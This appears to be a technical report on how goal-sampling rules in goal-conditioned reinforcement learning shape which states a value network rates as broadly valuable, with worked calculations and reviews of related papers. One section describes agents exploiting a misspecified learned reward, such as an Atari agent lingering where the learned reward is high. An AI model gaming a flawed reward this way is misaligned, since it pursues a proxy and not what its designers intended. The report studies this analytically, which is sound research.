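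If goals are drawn independently of the state, $p(g \mid s) = p(g)$, and the goal-blind mean is the average optimal value under the goal distribution. A network that ignores its goal input would therefore learn how broadly valuable each state is under the distribution of training goals, even though this is not an explicit training objective.

The contrast between the rooms can disappear if the choice of goal depends on the state. If the practice goals in each room are always ones the agent can reach from there, the goal-blind mean is 1 in both rooms, however many end states each has.

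States and goals can become dependent in the training data even when goals are uniform at the start of an episode. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a standard setup in which each episode begins with a starting state and a goal that stays fixed throughout. Blier and colleagues note that states and goals are then dependent because the agent spends its time on the way to its goal. In the two-door environment, the goal-blind means for rooms A and B are 0.33 and 0.67 if the agent chooses doors at random, 0.67 and 0.89 if it chooses the right door 80% of the time, and 1 in both rooms if it is always right. Practice at reaching goals can thus remove the contrast between the rooms from a goal-blind prediction.

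Even an exact solution can depend on how states and goals are sampled. In a large environment, a reward for reaching one precise state is so rare that ordinary updates almost never include it. Blier and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the reward's contribution directly. When states and goals are sampled dependently, their method can multiply all the values for a goal by a factor specific to that goal. This doesn't change the best policy for any one goal, but it does change the average of the values over goals.

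The goal-blind mean differs from what Modirshanechi and colleagues call the goal-agnostic value, which is the average score of policies that pursue one goal while being rewarded for another, drawn independently. Under uniform goals, the goal-agnostic value is 1/6 in both rooms, because wherever the agent ends up, there is a one in six chance that the state is the rewarded one. It therefore can't rank the rooms, whereas the goal-blind mean is much higher in room B.

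### One number per state

Between a network that ignores the goal and a table that stores every pair, there are networks with limited capacity. A simple model of one gives each state a single number $u(s)$ and each goal a single number $w(g)$, and predicts $V(s,g)$ as their product. This is a rank-one approximation. If goals are independent of states and we count the fork and the two rooms equally, the best choice minimises

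$$\sum_s \sum_g p(g)\,\bigl(V(s,g) - u(s)\,w(g)\bigr)^2.$$

Errors on a frequent goal cost more than equal errors on a rare one. Doubling every $u$ and halving every $w$ changes nothing, so we can set $u$ to 1 at the fork. If $q$ is the total probability of the goals behind door B, the solution is

$$u(B) = \frac{q}{1-q+\sqrt{1-3q(1-q)}}, \qquad u(A) = 1 - u(B).$$

| Practice goals | $u(A)$ | $u(B)$ | $u(\text{fork})$ | Goal-blind mean, A | Goal-blind mean, B |
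|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Engineer's | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Rooms A and B swap places, but the fork stays first because it is at least as good as either room for every goal, and $u$ is an average of $V(s,g)$ over goals with positive weights. These weights are proportional to $p(g)w(g)$ instead of $p(g)$. Because $w$ is larger for goals behind the door with more of the probability, the rooms differ more in $u$ than in the goal-blind mean.

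A rank-one model also has to rank the states in the same order for every goal. After uniform practice, when the goal is $a_1$, an agent at the fork estimates room B's value at 0.58 and room A's at 0.21, so it goes through the wrong door. After the engineer's practice, it makes the opposite mistake when the goal is $b_1$, estimating room A's value at 0.55 and room B's at 0.08. The agent behaves as if one room were valuable in itself, and the practice goals determine which room.

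How often each state appears in the training data also matters. If room B and the fork appear equally often, then under uniform goals $u(A)$ overtakes $u(B)$ once room A appears more than four times as often as either. The goal-blind mean doesn't change, because it is computed separately for each state.

These results depend on which version of the value the network learns. In their function-approximation methods, Blier and colleagues divide each goal's value by how often that goal occurs, a scaling they need for continuous environments. This multiplies the value of a goal with probability 0.05 by 20, and the value of a goal with probability 0.4 by 2.5. The goal-blind mean of these scaled values, $\sum_g p(g)\,V(s,g)/p(g)$, no longer depends on the goal distribution. It is the number of goals the agent can reach, which is 2 for room A, 4 for room B and 6 for the fork. In general, they describe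 this total as counting the distinct points the agent can reach, weighted by probability and discounted by time.

In the rank-one model, this scaling more than cancels the frequency weighting. Squared errors in the original values now have weight $1/p(g)$, so the rare goals count most. With the engineer's goals, $u$ becomes 0.03 for room A and 0.97 for room B, even though 80% of practice is behind door A. To predict which room a limited network will favour, we therefore need to know both the goal distribution and how the loss scales the values.

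### More capacity

Two numbers per state are enough to fit the fork and the rooms exactly, and the trace of the goal distribution then disappears from the predictions. But the agent also needs values at the end states, where $V(a_1,a_1)$ is 1 and $V(a_1,a_2)$ is 0. With all nine states included and counted equally, an exact fit takes six numbers per state. (The rank-one figures hardly move. They stay at 0.27 and 0.73 for uniform goals, and become 0.89 and 0.11 for the engineer's.)

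With fewer than six, the best approximation keeps the patterns that account for most of the squared value. This is a truncated singular value decomposition, which Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, use in a form weighted by a probability measure. The goal distribution affects the order in which patterns are added:

| Numbers per state | What the last one adds, uniform goals | What the last one adds, engineer's goals |
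|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overall ranking, with B above A | An overall ranking, with A above B |
| 2 | Tells the two doors apart | Tells $a_1$ from $a_2$ |
| 3 | Starts to separate end states behind one door | Tells the two doors apart |

With two numbers per state, an agent that practises all goals equally often goes through the correct door for every goal. An agent with the engineer's practice can tell his two favourite goals apart, but it wrongly goes through door A when asked for $b_1$. A limited model can therefore learn to distinguish frequent goals before it learns the basic route to a rare one.

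This result is about best approximations. The loss pushes a trained network toward the same behavior, but gradient descent may add patterns in a different order, and a large network may have enough capacity to learn all of them. How often each goal is sampled would then mostly affect how soon the network learns it.

### Factored values in goal-reaching agents

Value functions with separate parts for the state and the goal are an established design. Schaul and co-authors introduced universal value function approximators in 2015 so that one network could estimate values for many goals. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the architecture as three functions. One turns the state and action into a vector, another does the same for the goal, and the third combines the two vectors. What the network learns about one goal can then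 apply to similar goals. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) extends the approach to agents that choose among longer courses of action. Its supervised version fills in a table of values, decomposes the table into vectors, and trains networks to predict those vectors.

The simplest way to combine the vectors is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the results, $V(s,g) = \psi(s)\cdot\phi(g)$. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) uses this form and observes that the goal vector $\phi(g)$ is then the direction in which value increases fastest as the state vector changes. It follows that the average value over goals is

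$$\sum_g p(g)\,V(s,g) = \psi(s)\cdot\bar\phi, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_g p(g)\,\phi(g).$$

A single average goal vector is thus enough to rank states by how broadly valuable they are. If the vectors fit every value exactly, an engineer can switch to another goal distribution after training by recalculating $\bar\phi$. If the fit is only approximate, $\psi$ and $\phi$ still reflect the old distribution, even after $\bar\phi$ is recalculated.

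The product $\psi(s)\cdot\bar\phi$ differs from the optimal value for the mean reward function, which is only a lower bound on it and is the same in both rooms under uniform goals. Blier and colleagues point out more generally that goal-dependent values don't show how to optimise mixtures of goals. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) notes that a reward with this product form doesn't guarantee that the optimal value has the same form.

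How much a factored network loses depends on how well short vectors can represent the values. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) argues that the plain product is too restrictive, because it allows only linear relationships between states and goals. It instead makes the goal's vector depend on the state as well. Such a network can rank states differently for different goals, so the rank-one example doesn't directly apply to it.

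*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) analyzes how much a representation of the goal can leave out when values are zero exactly when the agent is at its goal. If two goals $g$ and $g'$ had the same code, the network would give them the same value at every state. The value at state $g$ is zero for goal $g$, so it would also have to be zero for goal $g'$, which is possible only if the goals are identical. A code that preserves every value must therefore distinguish all goals, even those that differ only in details that don't affect which action is best. Giving several goals the same code makes some values inaccurate, and the training loss influences which ones.

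Dubail and colleagues studied the compression of a related object, the successor measure, which records how much discounted time a fixed policy will spend at each state and action. They show that short vectors can't approximate it well, partly because it includes the agent's present position, which is different for every row of the table. The approximation improves when they leave out the first few steps. In a maze where an agent had to reach various goals, performance at a given vector length peaked when they skipped some steps. Blier and colleagues likewise expect short vectors to keep long-range structure and lose fine detail, such as a reward that alternates like the squares of a checkerboard.

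A network can also retain what it learns from practice goals when it moves on to another task. In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder on recorded Atari play with three objectives, including estimating goal-conditioned values. They then trained on each game's actual reward, with learning rates for the pretrained parts a hundred times lower than before. With 100,000 steps of play per game, the three objectives together did better than any one alone. Better recordings also improved performance, but the goals came from those recordings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the goal distribution from the effect of the states.

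These studies show that factored values are useful and that short vectors lose information, but none trains the same network under two goal distributions and compares the goal-independent components it learns. No other published experiment seems to do so either. The swap between rooms A and B comes from a calculation, and its size in a trained network is unknown.

### If the average were treated as reward

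A goal-independent component in a value function isn't a goal. An agent that uses its values only to choose routes may take a wrong door because of this component, but it receives no reward for being in room A. The component would matter more if a later stage of training, or a learned reward function, treated it as reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this kind of error in rewards learned from human choices. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for the sake of their health, and an assistant may conclude that they enjoy vegetables. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward with value if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals

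$$(1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the optimal value relative to the best achievable average reward, and $\beta$, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

The main example from Marklund and colleagues has three states. The agent usually waits a long time in a common state with reward 0. It can then move to an intermediate state with reward $-1$ per step, and from there to a goal that gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the start. The best policy is to keep making this trip. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is $M/20$ instead of $-1$, however, staying there appears better, because $M/20$ on every step gives a higher average than $M$ on rare occasions. The agent's true reward is then $-1$ per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed minimum degree of conflation leads to this outcome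 if $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

They also show how a standard method of learning rewards can produce complete conflation. The method assumes that people compare short pieces of behaviour by the reward each contains. If people also consider where each piece leads, the method recovers $V_*$ plus a constant instead of $r$, given unlimited data on single steps.

Marklund and colleagues expect severe effects in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with high value but below-average reward is easy to revisit. In a 2018 experiment that seems to fit, an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top rung, where the learned reward was high. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and they leave a general version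 to future work.

None of this concerns goal-conditioned values directly, but the same calculation applies if we replace $V_*$ with the goal-blind mean. Suppose the agent can wait at the fork, where that mean is 1, and that after uniform practice the mean at its goal is 1/6. Waiting gives a reward of $\beta$ per step, while staying at the goal gives $(1-\beta) + \beta/6$. Waiting is better only if $\beta$ is above 0.55. The threshold is this high because an agent that reaches an end state can keep receiving the true reward forever. If the agent could be at the goal on only one step in a hundred and received no reward on the other 99, a $\beta$ of just under 0.01 would be enough to make waiting better.

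If the agent could wait in the rooms but not at the fork, its practice goals would determine where it waited. It would wait in room B after uniform practice and in room A after the engineer's. A designer who wants to use such a component as guidance can more safely use a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, which rewards changes in an estimate of value without changing how policies rank. The agent would then be rewarded for moving into a room but not for staying there.

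## Goal sampling in goal-conditioned training

So far the engineer has chosen how often each practice goal comes up. In a real training run, a sampling rule in the code sets these frequencies, and engineers usually pick that rule to speed up learning, not to control which states look valuable. The rule still affects how states rank, because a network with limited capacity can end up giving each state close to its average value over the practice goals (the goal-blind mean of the previous section). Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

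### Uniform goals with a reward on arrival

The simplest rule makes every state equally likely to be the goal. Suppose the environment is deterministic and an episode ends with a reward of 1 when the agent arrives. If the shortest route from $s$ to $g$ takes $d(s,g)$ steps, then $V(s,g) = \gamma^{d(s,g)}$, and the average over $N$ goals is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \gamma^{d(s,g)}.$$

A goal that the agent can't reach from a state adds nothing to that state's score. A state scores well if it is close to many others, which favours central states. In an open 8-by-8 grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, one of the four central cells averages 0.67 and a corner cell 0.51. The gap is much smaller for a more patient agent, with averages of 0.96 and 0.93 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

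When $\gamma$ is close to 1, $\gamma^d$ is roughly $1 - (1-\gamma)d$, so if every goal is reachable, the state with the shortest average distance to the goals ranks highest. Modirshanechi and colleagues give the same approximation for stochastic environments, with the expected time to reach the goal in place of the distance.

Many implementations give a reward of $-1$ per step until the agent reaches the goal. The value is then $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $\gamma^d$ shifted and rescaled. The ranking stays the same, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ every contrast is a hundred times larger. Comparing contrasts between two codebases therefore requires first checking which reward each one uses.

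In the two-door environment, the effect of distance disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the averages return to 0.33 for room A and 0.67 for room B.

### What counts as reaching the goal

All this assumes that the agent earns its reward once, on arrival, with no deadline. The three definitions that Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish score a policy differently. Let $S_t$ be the agent's state at step $t$, and $T$ the step at which it first arrives at $g$:

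- With a persistent goal, the score is $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}P(S_t = g)$, the discounted share of its future that the agent spends at the goal.
- With exact timing, it is $P(S_K = g)$, the probability of being at the goal on step $K$.
- With an opportunity window, it is the average of $\gamma^{T-1}$, counting zero if $T$ is later than $K$.

The proof that the best policies can differ uses a small environment in which the safe route to the goal takes three steps. The agent can also jump, either from the start or after the first step, but a failed jump leaves it in a trap. An agent that reaches the goal stays there. The conditions of the proof hold, for example, when $K = 2$, $\gamma = 0.7$, and the jump succeeds 8% of the time from the start and 10% of the time after the first step.

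| Plan | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Walk all the way | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Each plan is best under a different definition. Walking all the way is best when the goal persists, because the agent is certain to arrive and then keeps collecting reward. It earns nothing under the other two definitions because the agent arrives one step too late. The better jump is best under exact timing, because arriving early earns nothing extra. The immediate jump is best under the opportunity window, because discounting reduces the return from waiting by more than the better jump's two extra percentage points add.

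The start of this environment has a best score of 0.49, 0.10 or 0.08 for the same goal, depending on the definition. The definition can thus change which states look broadly valuable even when the goal distribution stays fixed. If the agent in the 8-by-8 grid has a window of seven steps and no discount, a cell's average is the share of cells within seven steps of it, which is 0.98 for the central cell and 0.56 for the corner. The difference is 0.42, compared with 0.03 under a discounted arrival reward with $\gamma = 0.99$. With a window of 14 steps, every cell can reach every other in time and the difference vanishes. A one-step window can even put the fork below both rooms, because the fork's end states are all two steps away.

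If timing is exact, the environment is deterministic, and goals are uniform, the best average score from a given state is the number of states the agent could occupy at step $K$, divided by $N$. A result of Modirshanechi and colleagues implies that this score always ranks states in the same order as empowerment.

Under some conditions, the choice of definition doesn't affect behaviour. In a deterministic environment, the shortest path is best for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window. If there is no discount and the agent can wait in any state, going to the goal as fast as possible and staying there is best for both exact timing and an opportunity window. If the window never closes, the same stationary policies are best for a persistent goal and an opportunity window, even in a stochastic environment.

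However, identical policies don't guarantee identical averages. Suppose the agent in the grid has four moves and no way to wait, but stays where it is if it walks into the outer wall. It can stay at an edge cell indefinitely, but can occupy an interior cell only every second step. Under the formula that Modirshanechi and colleagues derive for a persistent goal, an interior goal is therefore worth only $1/(1+\gamma)$ times as much as an edge goal at the same distance, or about half when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Uniformly drawn goals then affect the average as if edge goals were drawn about twice as often as interior ones.

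### Goals drawn from the data

Drawing goals uniformly requires a list of all the states an agent could be asked to reach. An agent that sees camera images has no such list, but it can instead draw goals from the states it has already seen. Blier and colleagues write that goals are typically sampled from the same distribution as the training transitions.

The average value of a state $s$ is now $\sum_g \rho(g)V(s,g)$, where $\rho(g)$ is how often state $g$ occurs in the data. States near frequently visited states tend to score higher than states near many rarely visited ones. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ each occur in the data with frequency 0.4 and $b_1$ to $b_4$ each occur with frequency 0.05, the goal distribution is the same as the engineer's, and room A leads by 0.8 to 0.2.

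Even an unbiased agent can produce a record that hides room B's extra options. An agent that picks a door at random and then an end state at random ends a quarter of its episodes in each of $a_1$ and $a_2$ and an eighth in each of $b_1$ to $b_4$. If goals are drawn from these final states, the rooms tie at 0.5. More practice does not correct the imbalance if the agent samples goals in proportion to its past visits and reaches all of them, because the new visits have the same proportions as the old ones.

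One remedy is to leave the sampling alone and divide each goal's reward by its frequency, as in the previous section. The data weights then cancel in the average:

$$\sum_g \rho(g)\,\frac{V(s,g)}{\rho(g)} = \sum_g V(s,g).$$

Blier and colleagues need this scaling for continuous spaces. They argue that learning to reach arbitrary states isn't really a sparse-reward problem, because every state the agent visits is a success for some goal.

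The right-hand side weights all goals equally, as uniform sampling does, but includes only goals with $\rho(g) > 0$. If the agent has never opened door B, scaling cannot give room B any credit.

The cancellation also holds only on average, and rare goals make it noisy. Suppose we estimate the difference between the two rooms by sampling goals from the engineer's distribution. Each sample contributes $+20$ if the goal is behind door B, which happens one time in five, and $-2.5$ otherwise. The mean is correct, at 2, but the standard deviation of one sample is 9. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after 81 sampled goals, compared with 32 if goals are sampled uniformly. If a goal makes up a thousandth of the data, a single sample of it contributes 1,000.

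### Goals relabelled in hindsight

An agent sent to a distant goal usually fails, and if the only reward is at the goal, it learns little from the failed episode. *Hindsight Experience Replay* popularized a simple remedy, which is to store the episode as if the state the agent reached had been its goal. If the agent was supposed to go to $b_1$ but ended up at $a_2$, the episode becomes a successful demonstration of reaching $a_2$.

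The code can pick the new goal in several ways, and each fits some definitions of success better than others. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that the simplest rule, which uses the last state of a fixed-length episode, closely matches exact timing. Another common rule uses the state $k$ steps ahead, where $k$ is drawn with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$. This fits the persistent goal, because the chance of selecting $g$ is the discounted share of the future spent at $g$.

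Relabelled goals differ from all the earlier ones because they depend on the state. The goal always lies somewhere on the path that the agent actually took from there, so it is always reachable. Suppose the recorded path is a shortest path that never repeats a state and goes on indefinitely. A goal $k$ steps ahead is then worth $\gamma^k$, and the average over relabelled goals is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}\,\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

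That is just under 0.5 for a patient agent, and it is the same at every state on the path. A junction with forty exits therefore gets the same score as a corridor with one if the recorded agent walked straight through both.

Real recorded paths are less direct, which gives states different averages for reasons that have little to do with the options available from them. Suppose the recorded agent wanders, so that a state $k$ steps ahead on the path is only about $ck$ steps away, with $c$ below 1. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the average over relabelled goals becomes $1/(1+c)$. This is 1/2 for a direct path, 2/3 if the agent took twice as many steps as it needed, and close to 1 if it barely moved. Relabelled goals therefore give higher averages to states from which the data-collecting agent took a less direct path.

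The end of a recording has a similar effect. If the sampler uses the last recorded state whenever the random look-ahead would go past it, and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 100 steps from the end averages 0.56 on a direct path, and a state one step from the end averages 0.99.

### A current mixture

Training code often combines several sources of goals. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) present an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings and plans a chain of intermediate subgoals before each action. The goal used to train its value function is the current state with probability 0.2, a future state chosen by the geometric rule with probability 0.5, or a random state from the dataset with probability 0.3. They take this scheme from two earlier papers and say that it balances immediate rewards, long-horizon returns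 and broad coverage of the state space.

With this mixture, $\gamma$ close to 1 and a reward on arrival, only the random goals give the two rooms different values. When the goal is the current state, the value is 1 because the agent is already there. When the goal is a future state, it is the end state where the recorded agent settled, one step away, so the value is close to 1. (The $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ result doesn't apply because the path stops at the end state.) If the random goals are uniform over the six end states, the average value is $0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 \times \tfrac13 = 0.80$ in room A and $0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 \times \tfrac23 = 0.90$ in room B.

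| Practice goals | Room A | Room B | Which leads, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over end states | 0.33 | 0.67 | B, 0.33 |
| From a random explorer's final states | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| From data with the engineer's frequencies | 0.80 | 0.20 | A, 0.60 |
| Relabelled with future states only | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Mixture, random goals uniform | 0.80 | 0.90 | B, 0.10 |
| Mixture, random goals at the engineer's frequencies | 0.94 | 0.76 | A, 0.18 |

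The mixture shrinks the contrast between the rooms to 0.3 times what it is under the random goals alone, because the other 70% of goals add the same amount to both rooms. The last row is closer to what Choi and colleagues do, since their random goals come from the dataset and follow its frequencies. The dataset therefore determines which room scores higher.

The averages also depend on how success is defined. If the goal persists, an agent in room A can't get any reward for a goal of being in room A, because it has to move on. The first 20% of goals is then worth nothing in either room, which lowers the averages to 0.60 and 0.70 with uniform random goals but leaves the contrast unchanged.

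Choi and colleagues use the learned values to choose subgoals as well as to judge actions. The policy learns to propose recorded states as subgoals, and a state gets more weight the more its value for the final goal exceeds that of the current state. If the network overrates a state for every goal, that state gets more weight as a subgoal whatever the final goal is. Whether this happens in their agent is an open question. They report success rates on five fixed start–goal pairs per environment, the standard protocol for their benchmark, and these don't measure how the value function ranks states in general.

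### Curricula that change the goals

When the agent collects its own data, the sampler can also adapt to what the agent has done so far. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, divide such adaptive curricula into two families. One family uses novel goals to extend the set of states the agent has reached. The other uses goals of intermediate difficulty, on the theory that an agent learns little from goals it always or never reaches.

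Skew-Fit, a 2019 method, belongs to the first family. It fits a density model $\rho$ to the states the agent has achieved, then favours rare states by sampling goals in proportion to $\rho(g)^{1+\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 0. Setting $\alpha = 0$ samples from the data unchanged, while $\alpha = -1$ samples uniformly over everything the agent has reached. Up to a constant factor, this gives the same average reward as sampling from the data and scaling each reward by $\rho(g)^{\alpha}$, so density-scaled rewards are equivalent to the $\alpha = -1$ case.

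With data frequencies of 0.4 for each end state behind door A and 0.05 for each one behind door B, the rooms are equal when

$$2 \times 0.4^{1+\alpha} = 4 \times 0.05^{1+\alpha}.$$

Dividing gives $8^{1+\alpha} = 2$, so $1 + \alpha = 1/3$ and the rooms swap places at $\alpha = -2/3$.

| Sampling rule | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (plain data) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| $\alpha = -1/2$ | 0.59 | 0.41 |
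| $\alpha = -2/3$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\alpha = -1$ (uniform) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rarest goals only | 0 | 1 |

With $\alpha = -1/2$, room A is still ahead after the single round shown in the table. If the agent reaches the goals it samples, and the new visits replace the old data, the next round starts from a flatter distribution. Room A's average then falls from 0.80 to 0.59, 0.46 and 0.39 over three rounds, approaching 1/3, and room B is ahead after two. With a milder skew of $\alpha = -1/4$, room B needs four rounds to get ahead. If the agent keeps failing behind door B, both the data and the goals stay lopsided.

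MEGA (2020), short for maximum entropy gain exploration, is a softer form of the last row. It estimates the density of past achievements and prioritizes goals from the sparsest regions, at the boundary of what the agent has already reached. Suppose an agent has visited each end state behind door A 40 times and each one behind door B 5 times, and then always picks and reaches the least-visited end state. Its next 140 goals all lie behind door B, so room A's average is zero during that period. After that, the visits are even and the agent practises uniformly, which gives the visits the maximum entropy in the method's name.

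Castanet and colleagues object that methods of this kind model which states the agent has visited, regardless of which goal it was pursuing. An agent may have reached a state many times by accident without being able to reach it when it tries to. Goal GAN, a 2018 method in the second family, addresses this by training a generator network to propose goals and a discriminator network to learn which goals are of intermediate difficulty. Castanet and colleagues consider Goal GAN unstable because the generator can drift far outside the space of reachable goals.

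Their own method, Stein variational goal generation, trains a neural network on recent attempts to predict the probability $D(g)$ that the agent will succeed at goal $g$. A second model, fitted to all the states the agent has reached, estimates whether a candidate goal is valid. The method maintains a set of candidate goals, called particles, and repeatedly moves them towards valid goals of suitable difficulty while pushing them apart so that they don't all gather in one place. The agent draws its practice goals uniformly from the particles.

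The target density for the particles is proportional to $\exp(f(D(g)))$ times the validity score, where $f$ is a bell-shaped curve over the success probability. Castanet and colleagues compared five versions of the curve and found that medium difficulty worked best. For illustration, take $f(D) = 6D(1-D)$, which peaks at a success rate of one half, and treat all six end states as valid:

| Stage | Success at $a_1$, $a_2$ | Success at $b_1$ to $b_4$ | Room A | Room B |
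|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 2% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Middle | 95% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Late | 95% | 95% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The rooms' optimal values for individual goals are the same in all three rows. The agent's skill changes between rows, which changes the practice goals. A researcher who measured a goal-independent component in the early stage would conclude that the agent favours room A, while one who measured it in the middle stage would find a strong preference for room B. The final row is uniform because equally easy goals get equal weight.

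Castanet and colleagues prove that if the environment changes after the agent has mastered it, the sampler goes back to the goals that the change affects. If the mechanism behind door A jammed, the agent would get worse at reaching the goals there. Those goals would become uncertain again and attract particles, which would raise room A's average.

They evaluate success by coverage, the average over all valid goals with equal weight. The practice goals are not weighted equally, and early in training the rooms would rank differently under the two weightings.

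### An experiment with edge-biased goals

These figures are averages of optimal values, which a trained network may not reproduce. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) is one of the few studies that directly compare two goal distributions with everything else held fixed. It uses the open 8-by-8 grid, with four possible moves and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 16 steps. A small network estimates the value from the coordinates of the state and the goal.

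Under the uniform rule, each of the 64 cells is equally likely to be the goal. Under the edge-biased rule, the goal is one of the 28 edge cells in 70% of episodes and one of the 36 interior cells in the other 30%, so each edge cell is three times as likely to be the goal as each interior cell. Dash trained 20 networks under each rule, from different random seeds, for 500 episodes each. Each network had about eight episodes per goal under uniform sampling, compared with about twelve per edge goal and four per interior goal under edge bias.

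After training, Dash switched off exploration and ran every network from every starting cell to every other cell, 4,032 pairs in all. This test weights all goals equally, regardless of which goals the network trained on.

| | Uniform practice | Edge-biased practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success in the census | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Range across seeds | 0.26 to 0.67 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Success on edge goals | 0.31 | 0.34 |
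| Success on interior goals | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Biasing practice toward edge goals made the networks slightly better at reaching the edge and slightly worse at reaching the interior, and their overall success rate stayed about the same. The difference of 0.02 in the census is half its standard error, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.13. Two networks trained on the same goal distribution from different random starting points often differed far more than the averages for the two rules did.

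Dash presents the last two rows of the table as evaluation results, but they probably describe training episodes, where the agent was still making random moves. Weighted by the number of cells, they average 0.36 under both rules, well below 0.44 and 0.46. Weighting them instead by how often each kind of goal came up during training gives 0.36 and 0.35, exactly the success rates reported for training. The direction of the shift is plausible either way, but its size after training is uncertain.

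The experiment also provides little evidence about which states look broadly valuable, because it reports success by goal and not by starting cell. The grid is a poor place to look for a goal distribution that makes a corner more valuable than the centre. With exact values and $\gamma = 0.99$, the central cell's average value exceeds the corner's by 0.028 under uniform goals and by 0.022 under edge-biased ones. Even if every goal were an edge cell, the centre would lead by 0.948 to 0.933, because its average distance to the edge cells is 5.3 steps, compared with 7 for a corner. Sorting the census by starting cell wouldn't reveal these differences. No two cells are more than 14 steps apart, so a perfect agent would reach every goal from every start within the 16 steps allowed, and any pattern among the starts would reflect what the network had failed to learn.

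Dash analysed how those failures happen. For a fixed goal, a network without exploration always makes the same move from the same cell, so every route ends either at the goal or in a trap, which is a cell or loop that the agent never leaves. In 54% of the combinations of network and goal across five training set-ups, including a larger grid and one with walls, routes from at least half of all cells ended in a single trap, and more ended there than at the goal. The agent's moves from cells next to the goal often reveal the failure. In the main uniform setting, Dash predicted failure whenever the agent moved into the goal from at most half of the neighbouring cells. Of the goals this rule picked out, 92% had success rates below a quarter, and the rule caught 93% of all goals with success rates that low.

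A trap is a place that the network overrates for one particular goal. If the same cell trapped the agent under most goals, the network would be overrating it regardless of the goal, and this overrating would be the goal-independent component. One could check this with Dash's maps by counting how many goals share each trap and comparing the counts after uniform and edge-biased practice. If the shared traps shifted towards the edge consistently across the 20 seeds, that would be evidence that the practice goals had changed which states the network values in general.

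## Reward priors in zero-shot reinforcement learning

An agent trained to reach any given state still can't do tasks that have no goal state, such as running forwards as fast as possible, which earns reward on every step. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to cover these tasks too. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) describe it in two stages in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* The agent first learns from recorded steps that carry no rewards. Someone then specifies a reward function, either as a formula or by labelling some states with their rewards, and the agent must act well on it immediately, without further training or planning.

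With unlimited memory, a zero-shot agent could compute the best policy for every possible reward function in advance and look up the right one. Practical methods instead compress each reward function into a short task vector $z$ and learn a corresponding policy $\pi_z$. They are trained on task vectors or reward functions drawn from some distribution, which is an explicit or implicit reward prior.

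### Successor features and forward-backward representations

Successor features use the weighted-sum rewards $R_z(s) = \phi(s)\cdot z$ from earlier, with the task vector as the weights and $d$ state features, such as a robot's speed and the height of its torso. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of the features it will collect:

$$\psi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,s,\pi\Big].$$

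The policy's value for the task is then just $\psi^\pi(s)\cdot z$. When a new reward function $r$ arrives, the agent finds its task vector by linear regression over the recorded states,

$$z = \big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[r\,\phi],$$

and follows $\pi_z$. If the reward really is a weighted sum of the features and training has succeeded, this policy is optimal.

Forward-backward representations don't need a separate method for choosing features. They train two networks, $F$ and $B$, so that $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$ approximates the successor measure, the discounted time that the policy $\pi_z$ will spend at each future state $s'$. The task vector for a reward function is $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)B(s)]$. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes pre-training as maximising value for all tasks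 sampled from a prior over task vectors.

Touati and colleagues show that $F$ contains the successor features of a rescaled $B$. With $d$ numbers per state, both approaches are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of reward functions, so the choice of features matters a great deal. The paper tests forward-backward representations and ten ways of learning $\phi$ on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the score of an ordinary agent trained on the same recordings plus the task's rewards. The best successor features, which change slowly along recorded trajectories, averaged 74%, and most of the others performed erratically.

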